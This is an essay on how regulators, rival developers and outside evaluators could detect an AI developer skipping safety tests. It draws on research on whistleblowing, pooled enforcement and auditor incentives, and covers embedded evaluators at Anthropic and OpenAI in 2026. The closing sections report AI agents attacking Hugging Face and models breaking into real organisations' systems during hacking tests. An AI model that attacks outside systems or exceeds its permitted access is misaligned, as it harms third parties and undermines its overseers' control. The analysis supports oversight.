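The reward produces more true reports, yet the regulator finds fewer unsafe releases because it wastes more of its investigations. The screening rule loses five true reports but more than doubles the number of unsafe releases found. Casey and Niblett's *Noise Reduction* analyses how a reward system can obtain good information without letting bad information obscure it. It compares tips sent to an agency with False Claims Act lawsuits, which reporters bring themselves. Bringing a lawsuit takes money and time, which can discourage people with weak evidence but may also discourage honest people with strong evidence and little money.

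A regulator can also look for corroboration. In the starting case, if two parties independently report the same release, the chance that it is unsafe rises from 30% to 77%. But if B and C would both profit from A's delay, they might both report A for that reason, and the second report would then add very little. Several companies reportedly contacted the government about Anthropic's Fable 5, which is hard to interpret for the same reason.

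A regulator should sometimes act on a report that is probably false. If delaying A's release would cost everyone $100 million in total, and there is a 30% chance that the report is true, a delay is worthwhile when an unsafe release would cause more than about $333 million in harm. A release after a missed biological weapons test might easily cause more harm than that.

However, developers could easily exploit a rule that delayed every reported release. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that B would earn $20 million if the regulator held up A's model. B would earn this money even if the investigation later cleared A. If there were a one in four chance of proving that B had lied, the fine would have to exceed $80 million to make lying unprofitable on average. Fining every reporter whose claim turned out to be wrong would be easier than proving lies, but it would also deter an honest developer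 that was only 70% sure. A quick check before any delay would limit the damage from both lies and mistakes.

### Protecting reporters whose claims nobody can verify

Sometimes an investigation doesn't settle the matter. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, models this problem with a principal (here the regulator), an agent who may misbehave, and a monitor who sees what the agent does. The monitor may report truthfully, lie or say nothing. The agent can threaten to retaliate, but sees only whether the principal intervenes, not whether the monitor made a report.

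If the regulator inspects only developers that someone has reported, any developer it inspects knows there was a report. A can then warn B that it will retaliate after any inspection, and confidentiality doesn't protect B if nobody else could have known about the test. Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose that the regulator sometimes inspect a developer that nobody has reported and sometimes leave a reported one alone, so that an inspection is weaker evidence of a report.

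Suppose the regulator receives reports about 10% of developers, and inspects 60% of those developers and 20% of the rest. Out of 100 developers, it inspects six because of reports and 18 at random. An inspected developer therefore knows only that there is a one in four chance that somebody reported it. Intimidation also becomes less attractive to A, because to carry out its threat it would have to retaliate after random inspections too, when B might have said nothing.

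Under this protection, the regulator fails to inspect 40% of reported developers and uses three quarters of its inspections on developers that nobody has reported. With only five developers, the random inspections would have to be frequent to protect B at all. They might still be worthwhile, since they could find failures that no rival had noticed.

The model also explains why the number of reports is a poor measure of success. A regulator may receive no reports because developers are safe or because witnesses are afraid to come forward. If reports increase after it introduces better protection, this may be because more witnesses are willing to report, not because safety has worsened.

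### Complaints between drug companies

Drug companies in the United Kingdom regularly complain about one another's advertising. The industry has its own code on marketing prescription medicines, and the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority rules on complaints from doctors, the public and competitors. Anna Zetterqvist, Juan Merlo and Shai Mulinari studied its decisions from 2004 to 2012 and found that companies broke the code in more than one case a week on average.

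The scheme has three rules that discourage frivolous complaints from competitors. A company must first try to settle the matter with its rival. A senior executive must then approve any complaint. If the Authority finds no breach, the company that complained pays the administrative charge, which otherwise falls on the company that broke the code. Doctors and members of the public pay nothing in either case.

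The scheme gets complaints partly because advertising is public. A competitor can read a claim about a medicine, check it against published trials and send both to the Authority. It also has a strong private motive to complain, because it loses sales when a rival's claim misleads doctors. A skipped safety test is less visible and does less damage to B's sales. The charges in the drug scheme are also tiny compared with the companies' sales, so even an accurate complaint may do little to deter the next breach.

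A charge for unsuccessful complaints could transfer to AI fairly easily if it were small enough not to deter an honest developer with incomplete evidence. The rule about settling first is riskier. If B had to approach A before going to the regulator, A might quietly run the test, which would be the best outcome for everyone. But A would also learn who had discovered the problem, and could release the model before the regulator heard about it.

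## Paying for a shared monitor instead of punishing directly

Even with rewards, legal protection and duties to report, B still has to find A's omission and accuse A of it. The five developers could instead pay a common monitor to check that each has run the weapons test. The monitor would discover A's omission during its routine work, and A would have no particular rival to blame.

A monitor also avoids duplicated work. If each of the five developers checked its four rivals, they would make 20 checks, mostly from the outside. A monitor with access to the developers' records would need to make only five. And since members pay before anyone breaks the rules, a company can't save money by not checking its rivals, as B can when it stops comparing A's model with its own.

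But the monitor is itself a public good. If it makes A run the test, E is safer whether or not E helped pay for it, so the free-rider problem moves from reporting to funding. It should be easier to solve there, because everyone can see who hasn't paid.

### Why the pool has to fine those who don't pay

Sigmund and colleagues compared peer and pool punishment in a public goods game that players can decline to join. In their main example, a population of 100 repeatedly forms random groups of five. Anyone who joins can contribute 1 unit, which the game triples and divides equally among the other four players. If all five contribute, each gains 2 units, and if nobody contributes, they all get nothing. A player who stays out earns 1 unit.

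The table lists the five strategies. Its last two columns show what one newcomer earns in a group with four pool punishers. Each payment into the pool reduces every offender's earnings by 0.7 units, so four payers can fine each offender 2.8 units.

| Strategy | What it does | Newcomer earns if the pool fines only defectors | Newcomer earns if the pool also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool punisher | Contributes, and pays 0.7 into the pool beforehand | 1.3 | 1.3 |
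| Peer punisher | Contributes, and afterwards pays 0.7 to take 0.7 from each defector | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Second-order free-rider | Contributes, but pays nothing for enforcement | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Defector | Joins but contributes nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Non-participant | Stays out | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the pool fines only defectors, second-order free-riders earn more than pool punishers because they don't pay the fee. Peer punishers also earn more while nobody defects, because they don't pay the fee either and have no one to punish. Other players copy the more successful strategies, and the pool loses its funding. A population of peer punishers is more durable, because only chance can replace it while nobody defects.

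Sigmund and colleagues calculated what happens in the long run when players always copy whoever earns more and very rarely try a strategy at random. On average, a population of 100 pool punishers lasts for two of these random trials, while one of 100 peer punishers lasts for 400. Peer punishers dominate about 95% of the time and pool punishers 0.3%.

The result reverses once the pool also punishes those who don't pay into it. Every other strategy then earns less than the pool punishers' 1.3, so pool punishers take over and stay. Punishing second-order free-riders makes almost no difference to the success of peer punishment, because peer punishers can recognise a second-order free-rider only when that player fails to punish a defector.

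The fee also ends the regress in which each level of punishment needs another level to enforce it. It pays for fines on both defectors and non-payers, so no member can fund one kind of fine and leave the other to somebody else. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* finds that a pool also needs fines on non-payers when players interact only with their neighbours, and that these fines must be heavy enough to stop non-payers from prevailing. In the example above, any fine for non-payment larger than the 0.7 fee would make paying worthwhile.

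Punishment can start only because players may stay out of the game, as in Hauert and colleagues' model. AI developers can't avoid the danger by staying out, so something else, such as a law or a serious accident, would probably have to start the pool. Once everyone is paying, the option to stay out matters much less, because a lone defector earns only 0.2.

Detection is also automatic in this model, and the pool always fines the right people. A real monitor would have to find offences and be willing to report the companies that pay it.

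### The price of enforcement when nobody offends

In a population of pool punishers, each player earns 1.3 units per game, while peer punishers with nobody to punish earn 2. The pool therefore uses up 35% of the gain from cooperation. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability.

The comparison changes with the number of offenders, because a peer punisher pays for each one and a pool punisher pays a flat fee. The next table uses the same figures for a group of five in which everyone who doesn't defect is a punisher. The last column adds 0.2 units for each rival a peer punisher checks, a cost the model leaves out. The pool's fee of 0.7 would have to cover the monitor's checks.

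| Defectors in the group | Each pool punisher pays | Each peer punisher pays | Each peer punisher pays, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

If checks are free, peer punishment and the pool cost the same when each group has one defector. When only one group in ten has a defector, peer punishers pay 0.07 units each on average, a tenth of the pool's fee. But if each check costs more than 0.175 units, the pool is cheaper even in a year without offences. Finding out what a rival has done is expensive for AI developers, so they are probably closer to the last column.

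That column assumes that every peer punisher checks every rival, which is unlikely because each would prefer to rely on the others. If B alone did the checking, the group would spend 0.8 units when nobody offends, compared with 3.5 for the pool, but it would lose all its enforcement if B closed its checking team.

### Whether people will pay in advance

Yamagishi's 1986 experiment, the first on punishment in a public goods game, used a shared fund. Japanese students in groups of four could pay into the fund before they decided how much to contribute to the public good, and the experimenter used it to fine whoever contributed least. Students who distrusted others contributed little without the fund but were willing to pay for one that would make the others contribute. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 groups of four Americans and got the same main results. The Americans trusted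 one another more than the Japanese did and cooperated more without a fund, but the two nationalities did not clearly differ in how much they paid into it. A shared monitor may therefore appeal to rivals because they don't trust one another.

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested Sigmund and colleagues' model on 20 groups of five. In each round, a player could take a guaranteed €0.40 or join a game in which the experimenters multiplied each €0.50 contribution by 3.1. A pool punisher paid €0.50 into a pool, which the instructions called "police", to fine every offender €1. A peer punisher paid €0.50 to fine a single offender €1. The final game lasted 25 rounds, and from the eleventh, anyone who contributed but didn't punish faced the same fines as a defector.

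Eight of the groups could use both peer punishment and the police. In their last ten rounds, a majority of members paid for the police in 87.5% of rounds on average, and no group had three peer punishers in the same round. Another six groups had only the police. Few of their members paid for it before the fines for non-payers began, but afterwards both payments and contributions rose.

Average earnings in these six groups nevertheless fell by about a third. A player in a fully cooperative group earns €1.05 a round, and the police fee takes almost half of that. Traulsen and colleagues note that their groups would have done better by switching from the police to peer punishment. The researchers made pool punishment inefficient to find out whether people would choose it for its stability.

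Contrary to the model's prediction, groups with both options used the police slightly more than peer punishment before the fines for non-payers began. This may be because most people contributed, so peer punishers had few targets. The experimenters, rather than the participants, imposed the fines on non-payers, so the experiment shows that people will keep paying under such a rule, but not whether they would adopt it.

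People may need to experience sanctions before they accept them. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran the 2006 experiment that Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated. In each of 30 rounds, the members of seven 12-person groups each chose whether to play with sanctions. The share choosing sanctions rose from 37% in the first round to 93% in the last. Those who chose sanctions earned less than the others before the fifth round and more afterwards. In the last round, they contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens, while the few who still played without sanctions contributed 3.2.

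The initial reluctance to choose sanctions is less certain than the final result, because in the replication most players in Zurich and Valencia chose them from the start. Joining the group with sanctions was also free, and other players imposed the sanctions rather than a paid authority. Only about 22% of the high contributors in the original experiment punished low contributors, so most of those who benefited from enforcement left it to a minority.

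### How expensive a monitor can be

In *Self-Organization for Collective Action* (a 2011 working paper, published in a journal in 2014), Markussen, Putterman and Tyran had 260 students in Copenhagen vote, in groups of five, on whether to pay for an authority. Each student had 20 points a round, and each point put in the shared pot returned 0.4 points to every group member. After four rounds without sanctions, the students voted six times, each time choosing between two of three systems: no sanctions, peer punishment, and formal sanctions. Each vote applied to the next four rounds.

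Under formal sanctions, every member paid a fixed fee of 2 or 8 points a round and was fined a set amount for each point they kept. Keeping a point gains a player 0.6, so a fine of 0.8 per point deters a self-interested player but a fine of 0.4 doesn't. The table gives the share of groups that chose formal sanctions.

| Formal sanctions | Over no sanctions, first vote | Over peer punishment, last vote |
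|---|---|---|
| Fine of 0.8, fee of 2 | Over 70% | 57% |
| Fine of 0.8, fee of 8 | Under 20% | About a third |
| Fine of 0.4, fee of 2 | Nearly 60% | Under 40% |
| Fine of 0.4, fee of 8 | Under 10% | None |

Self-interested players should accept either fee when the fine is 0.8. If nobody contributes, each player has 20 points, and if everyone contributes everything, each has 40, so an effective authority is worth any fee below 20. But people contribute a good deal without sanctions, and members of a group that contributes 11 points each earn 31. The larger fine raises contributions to about 19 points and earnings to about 39 before the fee, so a fee of 8 cancels the gain.

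The same calculation applies to a shared monitor. Its value depends on how much it improves on what developers would do anyway, so members who believe everyone already tests properly will see little reason to pay for it. A's competitors may believe this until somebody discovers the skipped test.

The weak fine was also more useful than theory predicts. It raised contributions above the level without sanctions, but on average not by enough to cover even the lower fee. Markussen and colleagues found evidence that weak formal sanctions and peer punishment both worked better when the group had voted for them than when experimenters imposed them. Players who had been punished despite contributing a lot were more likely to prefer formal sanctions to peer punishment, which suggests that unfair retaliation could build support for a monitor.

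As in most experiments on peer punishment, players could see what everyone contributed without paying. If they had relied on the authority to identify free-riders, they might have accepted a higher fee.

### Who would fund it

Once a majority of a Copenhagen group had voted for the authority, everyone in the group had to pay for it, but a vote among AI developers could not bind a company that refused to take part.

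Suppose five developers play the same game, and a monitor can make its members run their tests. The monitor costs 6 units a round in total, which the members split equally. Outsiders run no tests.

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 20 |
| 2 | 13 | 36 |
| 3 | 22 | 44 |
| 4 | 30.5 | 52 |
| 5 | 38.8 | |

All five do well if they all join, but any one would do better by leaving if the other four continued. Three members can keep a monitor going. If one of them left, the other two would lose by continuing, so the monitor would close and the one that left would earn 20 instead of 22. Each therefore has a reason to stay, but would rather be one of the two outsiders, who earn twice as much.

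Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl show in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* that sanctioning institutions covering only some of the players can form in equilibrium. Participants in their experiment did set up institutions, but were generally unwilling to do so if others could free-ride. If developers felt the same way, B, C and D might refuse to fund a monitor that A had not joined, even if they would gain from it, though their refusal might persuade A to join. A monitor that covers only willing members could also miss the company whose conduct most needs checking.

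A low fee helps sustain support for a shared sanction scheme. In *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, a two-level experiment by Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, people could make a voluntary effort to build such a scheme. They sustained a high level of effort when it cost them little compared with the benefits of the public good.

Outside money might also help start a monitor. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, model a matching fund that rewards cooperators in a very large population, where pool punishment rarely emerges on its own. The rewards help the population move from free-riding to pool punishment, and the rewards eventually disappear. Rewarding people who pay for enforcement is an important part of the scheme. A government could similarly match developers' payments to a monitor for the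 first few years, though a group of five may have less need for matching because each payment matters so much.

A more lasting solution is to give members something valuable that outsiders can't have. The US nuclear industry did this with insurance.

### Nuclear power

The companies that run US nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all the companies. Every company with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO and pays for its work.

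INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other companies, and INPO grades the plant after the visit. Rees describes private meetings at which the companies' chief executives learn one another's grades. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also takes the grades into account in its premiums and requires the companies it insures to belong to INPO. A company that stopped paying for the monitor would risk its insurance. That risk has much the same effect as the fine on non-payers in Sigmund and colleagues' model.

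Embarrassment and premiums were not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then sent the owner a severe report on its management, and the company's two most senior executives left in 1988. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depends on the threat of action by the regulator.

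The industry's record improved greatly in INPO's first decade. For example, emergency shutdowns per reactor fell by well over half. But the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

Critics have objected to INPO's secrecy, and a public-interest group sued for access to safety reports that INPO had given the regulator. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them. INPO argued, much as the Frontier Model Forum does now, that companies would be less candid if outsiders could read what they said. INPO's reviews can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid. The damage had developed over several years despite visits from INPO and the regulator.

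This arrangement would be harder for AI developers to copy. In the 1980s most US electricity companies were regulated monopolies that served separate areas, so an engineer on loan from one company could inspect another's plant without learning how to take its customers. An engineer from B who inspected A's unreleased model would learn a great deal that B could use. A monitor for AI would probably need its own staff and so be more expensive.

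### Chemicals

The US chemical industry's association introduced its Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. At first they assessed their own progress, and no outside inspector checked it. The association could in theory expel members, but it did not publicly expel any for breaking the codes.

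Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the results in 2000, using the emissions that US factories must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared members with other chemical companies, allowing for factory size and type of business. Companies with higher emissions than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members.

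King and Lenox conclude that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit sanctions. Membership improved a company's public image whether or not the company cut its pollution, so companies with poor records had a reason to join and little reason to change. The comparison can't fully separate the programme's effect from other differences between members and non-members. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, who tried to correct for these differences in a 2013 study, also found that members polluted about 16% more than similar non-members. The association has since required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

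In another study that year, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership had reduced accidents by about two thirds. An accident can destroy the owner's factory and kill its employees, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Advice and shared standards may be enough to help companies avoid harming themselves. Like cutting emissions, the weapons test that A skipped protects outsiders, so a monitor without sanctions would probably do little to make A run it.

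## Whether a shared evaluator reports what it finds

An evaluator that tests all five developers' models would probably notice A's skipped test during its ordinary work. But that reduces the danger only if the evaluator tells someone who can act. If A pays the evaluator, controls its access and must approve what it publishes, the evaluator has its own reasons to keep quiet.

### What the evaluator can lose

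Suppose an evaluator earns the same profit from each of its five clients. If it reports A, A drops it, and each of the other four also leaves with probability k. If it hides what it found, there is a probability d that somebody exposes it and all five leave. The evaluator loses less by reporting when

1 + 4k < 5d.

If the other four clients are certain to stay, d has to exceed 20%. If each has a 25% chance of leaving, d has to exceed 40%. An evaluator whose only client is A can't gain by reporting, because it would lose A by reporting and has no other clients to lose if it is exposed. Having several clients therefore makes an evaluator more willing to report one of them.

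The accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that an auditor with many clients has more to lose by hiding one client's faults. But Arthur Andersen was among the largest auditors when it approved Enron's misleading accounts. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's revenue, but the account mattered far more to the Houston partners who ran it. An evaluator's staff could come to depend on a developer in the same way. The evaluator would also struggle to replace any developer it lost as a client, because there are only a few frontier developers.

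A contract can prevent a report even when the evaluator wants to make one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from the company's agreements with outside testers. A tester needs OpenAI's written approval before it publishes, and the tester's own findings count as OpenAI's confidential information. The tester may use that information only in its work for OpenAI and may not share it unless a law or court order requires it to. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had the final say over its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

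An evaluator with this kind of contract could not tell B what it had learnt about A. It could tell a regulator only if the law required it to, so a legal duty to report would help more than a law that allowed reports. A duty would also work better on an evaluator than on B, because B could escape it by no longer examining A's models, while examining models is the evaluator's business.

Evaluators have good reason to keep each client's information separate, since developers would not open their systems to an organisation that might pass their secrets to a rival. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reports that only the researchers directly involved know about its work on an unreleased model, including which developer made it, and that they discuss the model by codename. This prevents leaks, but it may also stop colleagues from noticing that two developers' models have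 the same fault.

An evaluator can still publish combined findings if its clients agree. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR sent each company a private report, and each company approved the non-public information about itself that METR disclosed. Readers could learn about a risk across four companies, but any of them could have withheld its part of the evidence.

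### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there that could pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report the results to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 of these factories over two years in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

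About half the factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in their smoke. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors typically reported readings just below the limit. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had complied. The factories also reduced their emissions, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

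Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly only under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their skill or character. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

The researchers changed several rules together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It would be risky to expect the same result from copying only the cheapest change, such as the central fund. The regulator in Gujarat could also act on honest readings by closing a factory or having its electricity cut off.

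For AI, developers could pay into a fund in advance, as in pool punishment, and a public body could assign an evaluator to each of them. A could then not reward a lenient evaluator or drop a strict one. Checking the evaluators would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the readings. Two competent teams might honestly disagree about whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, though they could more easily agree on whether A tested for this at all.

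### Paying auditors for vigilance

*Both Eyes Open* (Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, 2024) explains why paying auditors for each failure they find can go wrong. A government might prefer this to repeating the auditors' work, since it seems cheaper. In the paper's model, auditors choose whether to invest in better methods, and the government can't tell in advance which auditors have. AI companies can adapt to the quality of the audit they face.

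Suppose careful methods cost an auditor an extra 3 units per audit. Careless auditors never notice unsafe behaviour, so companies behave safely only when they face a careful one. The table compares two ways of paying auditors, assuming the government later discovers half of the failures they miss.

| Payment | Careful auditor earns | Careless auditor earns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for each failure found | −3 | 0 |
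| 10 for each audit, withheld if the auditor missed a failure | 7 | 5 |

Under what Bova and colleagues call bounty incentives, the government pays auditors only for the failures they find. A careful auditor makes its clients behave safely, so it has nothing to find and loses money. Auditors then stop investing in better methods, and companies can go back to being unsafe. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays auditors unless it finds evidence that they missed something they should have caught. In their example, careful auditing pays better as long as the government discovers more than 30% of the missed failures.

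An auditor that hides a failure would lose its fee, just like one that never looked. The scheme therefore encourages honest reporting as well as careful work, provided that unreported failures are later discovered often enough.

The scheme has a weakness if companies are safe whoever audits them, because a careless auditor then misses nothing and keeps its full fee. Carelessness can spread until a company takes advantage of it. The Gujarat checks avoided this problem because an auditor's reading could be wrong even at a clean factory. An AI regulator might get a similar effect by occasionally giving evaluators a model with a fault that the regulator already knows about.

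### What evaluators can publish in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each invite their own evaluators and negotiate terms with them. The evaluators are not assigned at random or paid from a central fund. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. These evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised something similar that month.

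METR was the first evaluator to receive this access, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, with six staff who can use internal tools | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
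| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, with six staff for four months | Redactions and delays, plus restrictions on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests, for six weeks | Redactions and delays, and no results about models that only OpenAI uses |
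| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The right to publish without a veto is a large improvement on OpenAI's 2025 contracts. Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not block METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research agreed OpenAI could ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

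A developer can also ask for a delay before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix what assessors find. A delay is reasonable when publication would help attackers, but it would be harmful if A used the time to release its untested model.

An evaluator can publish only what its access allows it to find. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that OpenAI's terms are much narrower than what Altman promised. Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could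 read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Suppose one of A's engineers wanted to tell an evaluator about the skipped test. Under Apollo Research's terms, the engineer might have to accept that management would know about the conversation. The evaluator also could not publish what the engineer said unless the company formally confirmed it or the evaluator established it independently. If the company refused to confirm it, the evaluator could disclose the refusal, which would warn readers that something was missing but might also cast suspicion on the engineer.

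The restriction on publishing results about internal models could matter even more. The model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face in July was an internal prototype, so such a restriction would have kept Transluce from publishing results about it. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a complete version of its findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. The committee's directors could act on a serious finding, but they belong to the organisation that Transluce is examining.

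The evaluators have at least secured the right to describe the restrictions they work under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. If every evaluator did this, a developer that refused ordinary requests would stand out from its rivals.

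### Payment and independence

Several of these evaluators already take no payment for their assessments, which removes the most obvious source of bias. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR says it is funded by donations. Transluce is also taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs.

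OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that payment never depended on the result, and that some assessors declined it. This rule prevents the company from paying for a favourable report, but an evaluator can still be swayed by the hope of another contract, which is probably the stronger temptation.

Goodfire faces a different conflict. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. It may still make the models safer, but outsiders should not count on Goodfire to report OpenAI.

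A donor-funded evaluator may also lack independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

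METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026 it published a review finding that one of Anthropic's risk reports had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated AI research. It also published an updated review that accounted for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, and an appendix on the differences between the two reviews (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR employee-like access five months later, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship.

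In November METR disagreed with Anthropic again. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

These reviews show that an invited evaluator can contradict its host on a question of judgement. They are weaker evidence about whether it would report deliberate misconduct, because disclosure could harm the company far more.

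In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe what was missing.

Rivalry therefore limits an outside evaluator too, though in a different way from B. METR doesn't compete with Anthropic and could see the evidence, but it couldn't publish the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on those points. A second evaluator with the same access could check that judgement without making the evidence public.

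### The fear of not being invited back

METR has described how its dependence on access affected one of its reports. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026.

In a footnote to the report, METR's researchers acknowledge that METR relies on good working relationships with companies and wants them to keep sharing information about such incidents. While working on the report, the researchers were conscious that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in". They say that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

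The admission is valuable because an evaluator rarely has a reason to make it. METR took no fee from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. Its concern was also partly for the public, which might learn less overall if a harsh report led every developer to investigate its next incident in private. But the same reasoning could justify softening almost any report, and readers cannot tell how much it changed this one.

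The report contained much that embarrassed OpenAI, including how many agents had joined the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI gave feedback on other matters. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text noted it.

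METR seems to have obtained more evidence by being open about the gaps in what it had. OpenAI originally invited METR's team for two days. It invited the team back for two more days after they questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, and for another two after a second draft noted that the data were incomplete. A company that wants credit for cooperating has a reason to fill gaps that the evaluator will otherwise describe in public.

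METR would not need an invitation if the law gave it access. The annual independent audits that Illinois will require should reduce evaluators' fear of being shut out altogether. But if a developer can choose among several auditors, a strict one may still lose the work, as in Gujarat under the old system.

An evaluator can also test a model without the developer's involvement if anyone can download the weights. METR has done this with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, but it could not learn from these evaluations whether either developer had skipped a test before release.

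### One vendor and four developers

In the spring of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real organisations' systems because one evaluator had connected its test environment to the internet by mistake. The evaluator was Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, a company that tests how well models can hack. Developers turn off some safeguards for these tests to measure what a model can do without them, so the test environment has to contain the model.

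OpenAI said its incidents resulted from a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the systems with live internet access, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic gave a similar explanation, blaming a configuration error. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), in one case Irregular gave models a fictional target whose name happened to match a real website. Irregular said this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open.

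| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Spring | Models reach real systems during Irregular's tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents attacked Hugging Face, in a separate incident |
| Late July | Anthropic searches its own test records, and Irregular informs the developers |
| By 7 August | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have made their incidents public |
| 18 September | Google confirms that its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems |
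| By 19 September | Irregular confirms that all four companies' incidents were part of the same issue |

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, and it found that its models had intruded into three organisations. The intrusions were so rare that a small sample would probably have missed them. If each had involved a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them.

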